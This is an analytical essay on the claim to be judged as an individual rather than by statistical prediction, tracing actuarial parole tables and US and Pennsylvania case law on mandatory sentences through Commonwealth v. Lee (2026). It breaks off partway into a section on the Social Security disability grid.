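# Do People Have a Claim to Individualized Judgment Rather Than Statistical Prediction?

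## What the claim is and what it is set against

The claim to individualized judgment is that whoever makes a serious decision about a person should weigh the facts of her own case, and not only how similar people turned out. Lawyers and philosophers often call it a right to be "treated as an individual." It comes up wherever an institution has to decide about large numbers of people, such as in sentencing, parole, bail, public benefits and insurance. The institution could decide with less effort by sorting people into categories and treating everyone in a category alike, or by predicting how a person will turn out from how similar people did before.

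An invented case shows all three. Nora Pike is 34 and has served four years of a ten-year sentence for an armed robbery in which she drove the car. She is now applying for parole.

Suppose state law denies parole to every armed robber who has served less than half the sentence. A clerk checks the crime and the time served, then rejects the application. Suppose instead that the parole board uses a statistical table. Pike, who is applying for parole, has one earlier conviction, a patchy work record and no breaches of prison rules, which puts her in a group with 200 earlier prisoners. Of those, 68 (34 percent) broke the terms of their parole. The board refuses anyone in a group above 30 percent, so it refuses her. Or suppose Pike tells the board that her husband planned the robbery and threatened her into driving, that he has since died, and that her sister has a room and a job waiting for her.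 The board believes her and grants her parole.

The half-sentence law is a rule, a legal command whose content lawmakers fix before the case arises, such as a speed limit of 55. A standard, such as "drive reasonably," gets its content only when someone decides the case. The half-sentence law rests on the generalization that armed robbers are dangerous to release early. A generalization is a statement that is true of a group on the whole but may be false of a given member. The board's table yields a statistical prediction, an estimate about a person based on how often an outcome occurred among people with the same recorded features. The 200 earlier prisoners are Pike's reference class, the people whose outcomes determine the probability the board assigns to her. The board exercises individualized judgment in the hearing, where it weighs the facts of her case, including facts that no rule or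 form listed in advance. To do this, it needs discretion, the legal authority to reach different outcomes after considering the case.

Barbara Underwood gave an early full statement of the question in "Law and the Crystal Ball," a 1979 law review article about decisions that depend on predicted behavior. She treated statistical inference and individualized judgment as two ways of making such predictions. So the board that listens to Pike and the board that uses the table are both trying to predict what she will do if released, but by different methods.

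### How an actuarial tool works

The table is built with the method life insurers use. In *Parole Prediction*, a review of the field's first decades, Schuessler (1955) compared the parole statistician to someone who tabulates deaths in a population and reads off the risk at each age. The builder of a tool picks features recorded in the files, sorts past people into groups by those features, and counts how often the outcome occurred in each group. Someone then sets a threshold, a rate above which the institution will refuse applicants. An official finds each new applicant's group, compares its rate with the threshold, and decides.

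Jorgensen (2021), in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, states the inference in its simplest form. If a person has feature G, and outcome F occurred at rate x among other people with G, then one should be about x confident that this person will show F. The rate comes entirely from other people's behavior, and cleaning the data or adding variables does not change that.

Illinois was the first state to use such a tool in parole decisions. *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice* (Stevenson and Cox, 2026) traces this to a scandal. In 1926, escaping prisoners killed a deputy warden, and police found letters showing that he and other prominent officials had been selling parole for cash and political favors. The governor appointed a commission of experts, including the University of Chicago sociologist Ernest Burgess, who developed a prediction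 method for its 1928 report. The tables were therefore introduced when discretion was distrusted in Illinois, with good reason.

Burgess took the records of 3,000 parolees, drawn equally from three prisons, and 21 items such as type of offense, number of associates and nationality. Within each item he looked for the subgroups that had violated parole less often than parolees overall. A man got one point for every such subgroup he belonged to. Burgess then grouped the men by total points and counted the violations. These are his results for 1,000 of them, as Schuessler reprints them:

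| Points | Men in group | Violated parole |
|---|---|---|
| 16–21 | 68 | 1.5% |
| 14–15 | 140 | 2.2% |
| 13 | 91 | 8.8% |
| 12 | 106 | 15.1% |
| 11 | 110 | 22.7% |
| 10 | 88 | 34.1% |
| 7–9 | 287 | 43.9% |
| 5–6 | 85 | 67.1% |
| 2–4 | 25 | 76.0% |

The violation rates vary widely between groups, but they are less useful to a parole board than that spread suggests. The percentages imply about 285 violators among the 1,000 men. A board that refused parole to every group with a rate above 50 percent would have held 110 men, of whom 76 would have violated and 34 would not, and it would have released the other 209 violators. With the threshold at 40 percent, it would have held 397 men, including 202 violators. We can't tell from the files which threshold is right, because that depends on how bad it is to hold a man who would have kept his parole, compared with releasing one who would not.

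The same figures give a rough measure of how much the table improves prediction. Someone without the table who predicted that every man would keep his parole would make 285 mistakes. Using the table with a threshold of one half reduces the mistakes to 243, about 15 percent fewer. In 1949 the sociologists Lloyd Ohlin and Otis Dudley Duncan made this kind of comparison for 22 published tables, and Schuessler gives the average reduction as 16 percent. Most prisoners fell in groups with rates close to the average, where a table is of little help.

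Illinois began using prediction in parole work in 1933. In *Protecting the Public by Parole and by Parole Prediction* (1936), an address to the American Prison Association, Burgess described three tables then in use. Joliet's table had nine groups, Pontiac's twelve and Menard's eighteen, and violation rates at Pontiac and Menard ranged from 1 to 99 percent. Burgess acknowledged that when an inmate falls in a group where 30 percent violate parole, the board still does not know whether he will be one of them. He warned against using the tables "too mechanically." The board made the decision, and it also used a psychiatrist's report, a parole officer's report on job and home, and a hearing of the prisoner himself.

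How well the rates held up is disputed. Burgess reported that parolees at one institution had violated 24.4 percent less often than the table predicted, which he attributed partly to the board's careful selection and better supervision. Later checks suggest that a general fall in violation rates explains the gap. Michael Hakeem compared 1,108 Illinois parolees of 1939 and 1940 with a table from 1938 and found violation rates consistently below the forecast. Ohlin found the same among 8,013 men paroled between 1936 and 1944. Rates were dropping at every level of the score, so even a board that had picked only good risks would have expected too many violations. A violation rate describes how earlier parolees behaved under the conditions of their time, and those conditions will have changed for the next applicant.

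According to Stevenson and Cox, the items used to calculate the score included race or nationality, "mental age," and a "social type" such as hobo, gangster or ne'er-do-well. They argue that the tool grew out of eugenic criminology, which blamed crime on inborn defect, though they add that these origins alone do not make its present use wrong. More relevant to the claim to individualized judgment is their finding that almost all the data dated from around the time of sentencing. The only item about behavior in prison was the man's punishment record, so a prisoner who had changed could hardly change his score. Risk tools now inform bail decisions in more than 1,000 US counties and sentencing in at least 27 states.

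### Four things a person might be asking for

When the board refuses Nora Pike because of its table, she complains that nobody treated her as an individual. She could mean at least four things.

Pike may want the board to consider more facts, such as her sister's offer of a room and a job, which is not in the table and ought to count for something. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, examines this kind of request through the example of a car insurer that quotes a high price to a skilled driver because she owns a red sports car, a type that crashes often. Her price may come down if she installs a black box that records her driving. The insurer can interpret her data only by comparing it with other drivers' data and accidents, so it has moved her into a better group rather than assessed her individually. If Pike wants only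 to have more facts considered, a longer form would satisfy her. Jorgensen thinks this misses the complaint and writes that "personalization is not the point." Actuarial tools can already tailor treatment very finely, and finer tailoring can leave a person worse off.

Pike may want the board to use evidence about her own conduct. She could then object to the table because it leads the board to hold her in prison because of what 68 strangers did. The philosopher Antony Duff, whom Jorgensen quotes, holds that respect for a person's autonomy forbids the state to call him dangerous until his own criminal conduct has shown that he is. This is hard to apply to Pike, because the robbery was her own conduct but someone still has to judge how much it shows about the next ten years. Jorgensen doubts that a prediction is disrespectful in itself. She would allow statistical tools in principle if people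 can know in advance which features count against them and can choose to avoid them, and if the burdens fall fairly.

People may also want a decision-maker who is free to depart from the rule. Under the half-sentence law, the board could have listened to the whole story about the husband and would still have had to refuse. The textbook chapter describes a state program that provided caregivers to people with illnesses and used a form that asked about foot problems. An assessor visited one applicant and recorded that there were none, because the applicant was an amputee. The assessor had seen the relevant fact and answered correctly, but the applicant needed somebody with the authority to set the form aside. The US Supreme Court dealt with the gravest version of this complaint in *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), when it struck down an automatic death sentence.

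Finally, Pike may want a human being to decide. The chapter suggests that removing people from the process can leave applicants feeling that the institution does not respect them enough to let them correct a mistake or explain their circumstances. That seems right, but having a human being involved did not help Pike when the clerk checked the length of her sentence.

A good hearing supplies all four, which is probably why people treat them as one thing, but a decision can have some without the others. When a judge consults COMPAS, a commercial risk score, a person decides and may be free to disregard the score, but the score still comes from other people's records. A computer could process every document in Pike's file without any person reading a page. A board could consider only her own conduct under a rule that left it no choice about the result.

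### The objection that all judgment generalizes

The legal scholar Frederick Schauer doubts that statistical prediction and individualized judgment differ as much as they seem to. In *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), he distinguishes generalizations that are true of every member of a group, such as that all bachelors are unmarried, from those that are true only on the whole. For example, bulldogs tend to have worse hips than most other dogs, but a particular bulldog may have excellent hips. Schauer is mostly interested in the second kind, which he regards as "an unavoidable feature of our decision-making existence."

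At Pike's hearing, every step of the board's reasoning relies on something true of people on the whole that may be false of Pike. Her account stayed consistent under questioning, and people whose accounts stay consistent are more often telling the truth, so the board believes that her husband threatened her. It thinks the danger has passed because people who offend under threat seldom offend again once the threat is gone. It gives weight to the sister's offer because prisoners with a job waiting tend to do better. Liu and Liang (2020) set out the same challenge for evidence in general, and quote Schauer's verdict that apparently individualized analysis is "simply an aggregate of stereotypes." In their example, hearing one person call another "sweetie" supports the belief that the two are a couple only because, usually, only couples talk that way.

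If Schauer is right, the table and the hearing differ in degree. The table relies on a few generalizations whose error rates someone has measured, and the hearing on a great many that nobody has. The unmeasured ones may be worse, which is a problem for anyone who prefers the hearing. Ferris Laune, the first actuary in the Illinois prisons, believed that intimate knowledge of a man would add to what the file held, so he asked several inmates for their hunches about the parole prospects of 150 prisoners they knew. By 1950 researchers could check the hunches against the behavior of 110 of those men. Schuessler reports that the hunches did not do quite as well as Burgess's points, and that neither method did much better than the overall rate. The study was small and used inmates rather than a parole board, but it gives no support to the idea that knowing someone personally yields a better forecast.

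Asking for ever more facts also leaves too few past cases to compare. Twenty-one yes-or-no items allow more than two million combinations, and Burgess had only 3,000 men. As the description of Pike gets fuller, fewer past prisoners match it, until it fits only Pike and there is no rate to calculate. Burgess got around this by adding up points, but his table then put any two men with ten points each at 34.1 percent, even if they had no favorable item in common. Schauer adds that information costs money and intrudes on privacy, so a decision-maker may reasonably stop before it has everything. The textbook chapter replies that the applicant often has the missing fact and would gladly volunteer it, and that a decision-maker adding up costs and benefits from its own side may leave out what the fact is worth to her.

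Schauer's objection is strongest against the request for more facts, because that is a request for a narrower group. It is much weaker against the demands for discretion and for a human decision-maker, because a person can want either without supposing that anyone can judge without generalizations. It is less clear how far the objection applies to the demand for evidence about one's own conduct. A witness who says she saw Pike at the wheel is useful to a court only because eyewitnesses are right often enough, which is also a generalization. But if Pike had stayed home that night, an honest witness would have given a different account, while the record of the 200 strangers would have been the same.

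## Mandatory death and life sentences in American constitutional law

American courts have given the claim to individualized judgment its strongest legal support in cases about the Eighth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids "cruel and unusual punishments." Most of these cases concern a mandatory penalty, a sentence that follows automatically from conviction of a listed crime. Like the amputee with the foot-problem form, the prisoner usually wants somebody with the authority to act on the facts. The US Supreme Court has granted this to anyone facing the death penalty and to juveniles facing life in prison with no possibility of release by a parole board (life without parole), but has refused it to adults facing prison. In 2026 Pennsylvania's highest court went further under the state's constitution.

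### Woodson v. North Carolina

In Furman v. Georgia (1972), the Court struck down the death penalty as states then applied it. Juries could choose between death and prison without guidance, and they chose death rarely and for no identifiable reason. Justice Potter Stewart compared a death sentence under such laws to being struck by lightning. Each of the five justices in the majority wrote separately, so state legislatures had to guess what would satisfy them. Florida, Georgia and Texas wrote standards to guide the choice of sentence. North Carolina's 1974 statute instead made death mandatory for every first-degree murder, including any murder committed during a robbery, burglary, rape, arson, kidnapping or other felony.

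On June 3, 1974, four men robbed a convenience store in the state. The prosecution's account appears in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976). James Tyrone Woodson had been drinking heavily that day. Luby Waxton came to his trailer, hit him in the face and threatened to kill him, to make him sober up and come along. Woodson took a rifle and stayed in the car as a lookout with Johnnie Lee Carroll, while Waxton and Leonard Tucker went into the store. Waxton shot the cashier dead at point-blank range, and Tucker carried out the money. A customer was seriously wounded. (Waxton said that Tucker had done the shooting.)

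Tucker and Carroll pleaded guilty to lesser offenses and testified for the state. The longer of Tucker's two sentences was 20 to 30 years. Waxton asked for the same deal as Tucker, and the prosecutor refused without giving a reason. Woodson would not plead guilty to any charge, saying that Waxton had forced him to take part. The jury convicted Waxton and Woodson of first-degree murder, for which the statute required a death sentence. Woodson was therefore sentenced to death although he had stayed in the car, while Tucker, who had gone inside and taken the money, went to prison. The statute had removed juries' discretion over the sentence, but prosecutors still had discretion over plea deals.

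The Supreme Court set aside the death sentences by five votes to four. Two of the five, William Brennan and Thurgood Marshall, thought the death penalty was always unconstitutional. The other three, Stewart, Lewis Powell and John Paul Stevens, wrote the plurality opinion, which had the support of the largest group on the winning side but not of a majority of the Court. They gave three reasons.

One reason was historical. The plurality concluded that Americans had rejected automatic death sentences. When the states adopted the Eighth Amendment in 1791, all of them made death the automatic sentence for certain crimes. Jurors disliked this enough to acquit people who were plainly guilty. Pennsylvania tried to solve the problem in 1794 by dividing murder into degrees and keeping the automatic sentence only for the first, but after other states copied the reform, juries still refused to convict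 in many first-degree cases. Tennessee let its juries choose the sentence in 1838, and by 1963 every jurisdiction that kept the death penalty for murder had done the same. In Washington, D.C., one of the last to change, juries had convicted in only 12 of 60 first-degree murder trials between 1953 and early 1960.

In dissent, Justice William Rehnquist argued that a few stubborn jurors could have caused many of the refusals to convict, since a jury had to be unanimous. He added that some legislators had given juries a choice because they wanted more convictions, not because they thought automatic death sentences cruel, and that ten states had returned to mandatory death sentences after Furman. The plurality replied that acquittals need unanimity too, and that courts had regularly kept opponents of the death penalty off capital juries. Still, Rehnquist seems right that the history is better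 evidence that mandatory sentences worked badly than that people thought them immoral.

The plurality also thought North Carolina's statute failed in its purpose, which was to cure the arbitrariness that the U.S. Supreme Court had condemned in Furman. It said the new laws had "simply papered over" the problem, because jurors who found death too harsh could still refuse to convict. They would now be doing so against their oath, with no standards to guide them and no way for an appeal court to check them.

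The remaining reason matters most for the claim to individualized judgment. The plurality held that the sentencer must be able to consider the defendant's character and record and the circumstances of the offense before imposing death. It said that a process that leaves these out treats convicted people "as members of a faceless, undifferentiated mass." Woodson had evidence that he was drunk, that a violent man had threatened his life, and that he never entered the store. The statute made all of it irrelevant once the jury found him guilty. The plurality held only that someone with the power to spare him had to be able to consider his part in the crime. It expressly left open whether death would be disproportionate to that part.

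Two arguments support this holding. The first is that the Eighth Amendment rests on what the plurality called a "fundamental respect for humanity." This argument applies to prison sentences too, because a person facing 40 years in prison is as human as a person facing execution. The second is about reliability. Death is final and so differs in kind from any prison term, which means the state needs to be surer that it has picked the right people. The plurality used this second argument to limit the right to capital cases. In other cases, it said, the practice of fitting the sentence to the offender "generally reflects simply enlightened policy," and the Constitution does not require it.

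Woodson does not forbid prediction. On the same day, in Jurek v. Texas, the Court upheld a law that required jurors to decide whether a murderer would probably be violent again. The justices in the lead opinion noted that judges and parole boards routinely make such forecasts. They approved the Texas law because the jury could also hear mitigating evidence, meaning facts about the offender or the offense offered as reasons for a lesser sentence. Individualized judgment in capital law is therefore compatible with prediction, but not with a rule that leaves nobody free to respond to what they learn about the case.

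### An open list and no exceptions

Ohio tried a middle course, allowing a judge to spare a murderer only after finding that the victim had helped bring about the crime, that the offender had acted under duress, coercion or strong provocation, or that the crime was mainly the product of psychosis or mental deficiency. Sandra Lockett, aged 21, waited in the getaway car while her accomplices robbed a pawnshop, and one of them killed the owner when he grabbed at the gun. Her age, her small part in the crime and a psychologist's good opinion of her prospects were not separate grounds for sparing her. The judge said he had no alternative and sentenced her to death.

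In Lockett v. Ohio (1978), the Supreme Court overturned a death sentence, and a plurality held that in nearly all capital cases the law may not stop the sentencer from considering any aspect of the defendant's character or record, or any circumstance of the offense, that the defendant offers as a reason for mercy. A majority adopted the principle in Eddings v. Oklahoma (1982), where a judge had believed that he could not consider a 16-year-old's violent upbringing. The sentencer may give such evidence little weight but may not refuse to consider it. Legislators can still list the factors that count against a defendant, but they can't restrict the factors in his favor to a fixed list, because a defendant may offer one that they didn't anticipate.

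The Woodson plurality left open whether death sentences could be mandatory for murder by a prisoner already serving life. This looked like the best case for a rule because the category is tiny, it partly reflects the offender's own record, and a life prisoner may think he has nothing left to lose. Under such a law, a Nevada court sentenced Raymond Shuman to death for killing a fellow prisoner while serving life without parole for an earlier murder.

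The Court struck that law down too, in Sumner v. Shuman (1987). Justice Harry Blackmun reasoned that a life sentence and a murder conviction reveal very little about either crime. One life prisoner may have killed several people and another may have been the lookout at a robbery, and the killing in prison may have been planned or may have happened in a fight. Nevada also did not need an automatic death sentence to deter life prisoners, since a jury could still choose death after hearing the evidence. After Shuman, it is hard to think of any category of murder that a legislature could define tightly enough to make a hearing unnecessary.

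### The conflict with Furman

Lockett and Furman are in tension. In Furman, the Court condemned a system in which juries could impose or withhold a death sentence for any reason, but in Lockett it held that juries must be free to withhold one for almost any reason related to the defendant or the crime. If one jury may treat a miserable childhood as decisive and another may give it no weight, two people with the same history who commit the same crime can receive different sentences, and no appeal court can say that either jury made a mistake.

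Justice Antonin Scalia made this objection in Walton v. Arizona (1990). Other justices had spoken of a tension between the two lines of cases, which he compared to speaking of a tension between the Allies and the Axis Powers in World War II. He thought a court had to choose between the two lines, and he announced that he would no longer vote to enforce the rule of Woodson and Lockett. Blackmun, who had voted to uphold the death penalty in both Furman and Woodson, agreed that nobody could reconcile the two demands. But in Callins v. Collins (1994) he concluded that no death sentence could be lawful, because the Constitution requires both consistency and individual fairness, and twenty years of effort had failed to deliver them together.

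Some evidence supports critics' fears about discretion. In McCleskey v. Kemp (1987), the Court considered a study of more than 2,000 Georgia murder cases. It found that the odds of a death sentence were 4.3 times as high when the victim was white as when the victim was black, after allowing for dozens of other factors. The Court assumed that the study was valid but ruled against Warren McCleskey, five to four, because the figures did not prove that anyone had discriminated in his own case. Here the state, rather than the defendant, benefited from the idea that group statistics can't settle what happened to one person.

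Stevens's dissent in Walton is the best-known reply to Scalia. He pictured all killings as a pyramid. Near the base, firm rules must exempt most killers from execution. At the top, jurors must be free to show mercy to the few who remain. On this view Furman governs the first stage and Lockett the second, so they do not conflict. Somewhat unpredictable mercy does less harm if everyone who might receive it has committed one of the worst crimes.

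The reply is sound in principle, but it depends on legislatures keeping the group of defendants eligible for death small, and many have not. When the Court declined to hear Hidalgo v. Arizona in 2018, Justice Stephen Breyer described evidence that about 98 percent of first-degree murder defendants in Maricopa County were eligible for death. When the law excludes so few defendants, prosecutors and jurors make nearly all the decisions about who is sentenced to death, much as they did before 1972.

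Powell had given a different answer in Eddings, writing that "a consistency produced by ignoring individual differences is a false consistency." That is a good argument against North Carolina's statute, which treated Woodson and Waxton alike, but a weaker defense of a system in which juries weigh the same differences differently.

### Categories that protect people

In Roper v. Simmons (2005), the Court barred the death penalty for all crimes committed before the age of 18, without requiring that offenders be judged individually. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that juveniles are less mature than adults, more open to pressure from others, and less settled in character. These are generalizations, and he accepted that some 17-year-olds are mature enough to deserve the death penalty.

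A jury could in theory have picked those few out. Kennedy thought the risk of error was too high, because a brutal enough crime might overpower any argument based on the defendant's youth. At Christopher Simmons's own trial, the prosecutor had told the jurors that the defendant's age ought to frighten them. Youth also raises a person's score on many of the risk tools that judges now consult. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor dissented, arguing that juries could weigh maturity case by case and that the new rule would spare some offenders who did not deserve it.

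The Court insisted on individual judgment in Woodson and distrusted it in Roper, but the cases can be reconciled by looking at what happens to people whom the generalization fits badly. They are executed under a mandatory death sentence and spared under Roper's rule. A mature and cold-blooded 17-year-old has no complaint that the Court misjudged him. His victim's family or the state might complain, but neither is claiming a right to be treated as an individual. The claim to individualized judgment is therefore mainly a complaint about generalizations that harm the people they misdescribe.

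Someone must still decide who belongs to a protected category. Intellectual disability, which the Court made a bar to execution in Atkins v. Virginia (2002), is harder to check than age. Florida would hear further evidence of disability only from prisoners who had scored 70 or below on an IQ test. The scores that the sentencing court admitted for Freddie Lee Hall ranged from 71 to 80, so Florida refused to hear the rest of his evidence.

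IQ tests have a known margin of error. If the same person could take a test many times without learning from it, the scores would scatter around some average, which psychologists call the true score. The standard error of measurement describes the width of that scatter, and for the tests at issue it was about 2.5 points. A 95 percent interval extends roughly two standard errors on either side of the observed score:

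71 ± (1.96 × 2.5) = 71 ± 4.9, or about 66 to 76

One standard error on each side gives a range of 68.5 to 73.5, with 68 percent confidence. Florida's cut-off of 70 falls inside both ranges. If the errors follow a normal curve and we know nothing else about the person, someone who scored 71 has about a 34 percent chance of having a true score of 70 or less.

In Hall v. Florida (2014), the Court held five to four that a state may not treat an IQ score as final. The state may still use the score, but when it falls within the test's margin of error, the state must let the prisoner present other evidence of intellectual disability, including evidence about how he copes with everyday life.

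Statistics helped the prisoner in this case. Psychologists calculate a test's margin of error from many other people's scores, and without that work nobody could have shown that a score of 71 was inconclusive. The one-in-three figure also depends on a reference class. Scores near 70 are rare in the general population, where the average is 100 and the standard deviation is 15, so an observed 71 is a little more likely to be an unlucky result from someone whose true score is higher. Allowing for that lowers the chance to about 23 percent.

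Hamm v. Smith, which the Supreme Court heard in December 2025, concerned how courts should treat multiple IQ scores. Joseph Smith, an Alabama prisoner, had scores of 72, 74, 74, 75 and 78. The lowest, taken alone, has an interval of about 67 to 77, which includes 70. The average of the five is 74.6. If the errors on the tests were independent, the standard error of the average would be 2.5 divided by the square root of five, or 1.1, and the interval would run from about 72.4 to 76.8, which excludes 70. But the errors are probably not independent, because practice helps on a second test and some sources of error recur when the same person is tested again, so the real interval is wider. The choice of method could determine whether Smith is executed, and IQ testing cannot settle which method to use. The lower courts had also considered how well he functioned in daily life, and had ruled in his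 favor.

### Prison sentences

Ronald Harmelin had no earlier felony convictions when Michigan gave him a mandatory sentence of life without parole for possessing more than 650 grams of cocaine. He asked the Supreme Court to extend Woodson to the harshest prison sentence. The Court refused by five votes to four in Harmelin v. Michigan (1991), and the majority kept Woodson's argument about reliability but not its argument about respect. Scalia wrote that a sentence is not cruel and unusual just because it is mandatory, and that only capital defendants have a right to individual consideration, because death is different.

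Twenty-one years later the Court extended the right to one group of prisoners. In Miller v. Alabama (2012), it struck down mandatory life without parole for people who were under 18 when they committed murder. Justice Elena Kagan relied on Roper, and on Graham v. Florida (2010), which had barred life without parole for juveniles who committed crimes other than homicide, for the idea that children are less culpable and more able to change. She relied on Woodson and Lockett for the requirement that a sentencer consider the particular offender before imposing the worst penalty available. Juvenile murderers could still be sentenced to life without parole, but a judge or jury first had to be able to consider the defendant's age, home life, part in the crime and chances of reform.

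In Montgomery v. Louisiana (2016), the Court made Miller retroactive and described life without parole as fit only for the rare juvenile who is permanently incorrigible. Many lawyers concluded that a judge must find a defendant incorrigible before imposing the sentence. Brett Jones, who had stabbed his grandfather to death at 15, made this argument after a Mississippi judge resentenced him to life without parole. The Court rejected it by six votes to three in Jones v. Mississippi (2021). Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that a discretionary sentencing system is "both constitutionally necessary and constitutionally sufficient." The judge need not find that the defendant is incorrigible and need not explain the sentence.

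Jones nearly reduces the right to a requirement that the judge could have imposed a different sentence. In theory the judge must still consider the defendant's youth. Kavanaugh thought this would happen by itself, since any competent defense lawyer will raise it and a judge with discretion can hardly avoid thinking about it. But an appeals court has almost no way to check. If one judge agonizes for a week over a boy's childhood and another makes up his mind before the hearing starts, their sentences look identical on appeal as long as both had discretion, heard the evidence and gave no reasons.

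Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in dissent that Jones emptied Miller of its content. She pointed out that Mississippi had reimposed life without parole on more than a quarter of the juveniles it resentenced, while Pennsylvania had done so for fewer than 2 percent. At the time, Pennsylvania's courts presumed that a juvenile should not get the sentence and made prosecutors prove otherwise beyond a reasonable doubt. The figures support Sotomayor's view that discretion alone offers little protection, but they also show that it offers some, because under the old mandatory laws every one of these prisoners would have stayed in prison for life. Jones doesn't ensure that the facts of a person's case will affect the sentence.

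### Commonwealth v. Lee

On October 14, 2014, two armed men with partly covered faces entered a house in Pittsburgh and forced Leonard Butler and Tina Chapple into the basement. According to the Pennsylvania Supreme Court's *Commonwealth v. Lee* (2026), the men made the couple kneel and demanded money, and one of them used a taser on Butler several times. Derek Lee, whom Chapple later called "the meaner one," hit Butler in the face with a pistol, took his watch and ran upstairs. The other man, Paul Durham, stayed behind, and Butler was fatally shot while struggling with him for the gun.

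A jury acquitted Lee of first-degree murder, which requires an intent to kill, and convicted him of second-degree murder. In Pennsylvania that crime covers anyone who takes part in a robbery, burglary, rape, arson or kidnapping in which a criminal killing occurs, even if he did not kill or intend to kill anyone. The malice needed for murder was inferred from the decision to commit the underlying felony. Lee and Durham both received the mandatory sentence of life without parole.

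Lee lost his federal constitutional claim. All the justices agreed that the US Supreme Court had given this kind of protection only to juveniles and people facing the death penalty. But the Pennsylvania Constitution forbids "cruel punishments" and omits the words "and unusual." Chief Justice Debra Todd gave weight to the omission and to the views of the men who wrote the clause in 1790, many of whom thought any punishment harsher than necessary was cruel. Other state courts had taken similar steps. Michigan's constitution forbids "cruel or unusual" punishments, and in 1992 its supreme court relied on that wording to strike down the cocaine penalty that the US Supreme Court had upheld in Harmelin.

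Todd's main argument was that the sentence ignored differences in culpability. She wrote that the crime of second-degree murder does not distinguish between "the lookout, and the killer who pulls ..." and the sentence treated both the same as someone who had planned a killing. She then considered the usual purposes of punishment. Retribution should depend on personal guilt, which nobody had assessed. Permanent confinement makes sense for people who will always be dangerous, and some of these prisoners will not be. Deterrence normally calls for a heavier penalty for a worse crime, but this law added no penalty for a robber who killed on purpose. Justice Sallie Mundy agreed with the result but not with the point about deterrence. She wrote that someone who knows that any death during a robbery will put him in prison for life has a strong reason not to rob, whatever the penalty for planned murder.

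The lookout does not represent Lee well, since Lee beat a kneeling man with a gun. That does not undermine the ruling, because the court was judging the statute and not his sentence. But the ruling does not guarantee Lee a chance at parole. On remand the trial judge must consider his individual culpability, and may then either impose life without parole again or set a maximum of life with a minimum term, after which he can apply for parole. Mundy described the right, in terms borrowed from the juvenile cases, as a right to a certain process rather than a particular outcome.

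Justice Kevin Brobson, who dissented in part, thought the process too vague. Telling a judge only to consider "individual culpability" "invites widely disparate outcomes," he wrote, which is the same complaint made in Furman. He suggested some factors to consider: whether the offender was armed, used violence, threatened anyone, was present at the killing, or had a chance to prevent it. Most of these would count against Lee, who was armed and violent. His main advantage is that he had gone upstairs before the killing. Such a list would make sentences more consistent, but judges would have to be free to consider other factors too, or it would repeat Ohio's mistake in Lockett.

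The right the court recognized is narrower than Woodson's in two respects. First, first-degree murderers in Pennsylvania can still receive automatic life without parole. Todd reasoned that the jury has already found an intent to kill, so the verdict measures culpability. That leaves out the other factors the Woodson plurality wanted considered, such as a miserable childhood or a clean record. Second, the assessment can come very late, since the court required it "either at sentencing or through parole." A legislature could apparently comply by letting every prisoner apply for parole after several decades. According to Brobson, no court reviews the parole board's refusals. The justices also did not consider whether the board could rely on a statistical table like the ones Burgess built.

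The court suspended its ruling for 120 days so that legislators could act. Law (2026), in *Pennsylvania Lifers Fight to Break Legislative Stalemate*, reports that the two chambers passed rival bills and never agreed. The Republican Senate's bill would require people already convicted to serve at least 35 years before seeking parole, and the Democratic House's bill would require 30. For future cases, the Senate bill would also set a 35-year minimum, with some exceptions, and keep life without parole as an option, while the House bill would set no mandatory minimum. On July 31 the justices refused to extend the suspension by another 120 days. Justice Kevin Dougherty, joined by Mundy, dissented because he thought the legislators had run out of time rather than deadlocked, according to The Express' *Pa. Supreme Court rejects extension of stay in life without parole* (2026).

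The Pennsylvania Supreme Court did not decide whether its ruling applies to the about 1,100 people serving the sentence it struck down. Ohl (2026), in *PA lifers turn to Supreme Court for sentencing relief*, reported in September that prisoners had asked the justices to open resentencing to more than 1,000 people. So far the court has ordered new sentencing for some prisoners whose first appeals were still under way, including Daquan Allen on October 6 (*Commonwealth v. Allen*, 2026) and Antonio Kelly on November 9 (*Commonwealth v. Kelly*, 2026). Democrats won full control of the state government on November 3, which makes a statute more likely. As of mid-November, Law found, prisoners were still asking the courts to enforce the ruling.

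### Extending the right to every felony

William Berry, a law professor at the University of Mississippi, would go much further than Pennsylvania. In *Individualized Sentencing* (2019), he argued that the Eighth Amendment should guarantee individual consideration in every felony case. The Supreme Court based the right in Woodson and Miller on the severity of the punishments, and Berry argues that felony convictions are severe too, because they can lead to years in prison and then the loss of voting rights, a job or a home. His proposal would require the Court to overrule Harmelin and would threaten mandatory minimum sentences as well as mandatory life terms.

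Severity is a poor basis for limiting the right to individualized sentencing. Life without parole resembles death in some ways, as the Court said in Graham, but a 50-year sentence resembles life without parole at least as closely. North Carolina's supreme court held in 2022 that a juvenile who must wait more than 40 years for parole is in effect serving life without parole. Judges who accept that reasoning must explain why 40 years triggers the right and 35 does not. And if the right ultimately rests on respect for persons, as part of the Woodson opinion suggests, the length of the sentence should not decide who gets a hearing.

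Legislators passed mandatory minimums partly because judges were giving very different sentences for similar crimes, and Berry's rule would restore some of the discretion that allowed this. But mandatory minimums have mostly moved discretion from judges to prosecutors. A prosecutor who chooses between a charge that carries a ten-year minimum and one that does not is making an individual decision about the defendant, as the prosecutor did when he accepted Tucker's plea and refused Waxton's. Prosecutors usually make these decisions in private and without giving reasons, while judges have to act in open court.

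The proposal would also probably cost less than it seems to. State courts convicted about 1.1 million people of felonies in 2006, and they could not possibly examine each person's life as fully as a capital defense team does. But if Jones defines what the right requires, a judge would need only the legal authority to go below the minimum and a chance to hear why she should. Most felony courts could provide that chance in the sentencing hearings they already hold. Extending the right to everyone on those terms would end many automatic sentences, but a judge could still give every defendant the same sentence.

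## The disability benefits grid and the choice between rules and standards

Felony courts already hold sentencing hearings, so letting a judge listen adds little work. The choice is harder for an agency that decides millions of claims. People filed about 2.3 million claims for US Social Security disability benefits in fiscal 1981, and more than a quarter of a million required a hearing. The Social Security Administration decides many claims with a published table, known as the grid. In *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court agreed that the law calls for individualized hearings but upheld the table. The Court split the decision into two questions and held that only one of them was about the claimant.

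### Carmen Campbell's claim

Carmen Campbell worked as a hotel maid until a back condition and high blood pressure stopped her. She applied for benefits in 1979, and after the agency refused she asked for a hearing before an administrative law judge, who decides such cases within the agency. To qualify, she had to be unable to do her old job or, given her age, education and work experience, any other substantial work that existed in the national economy. It did not matter whether such a job existed near her home or whether anyone would hire her.

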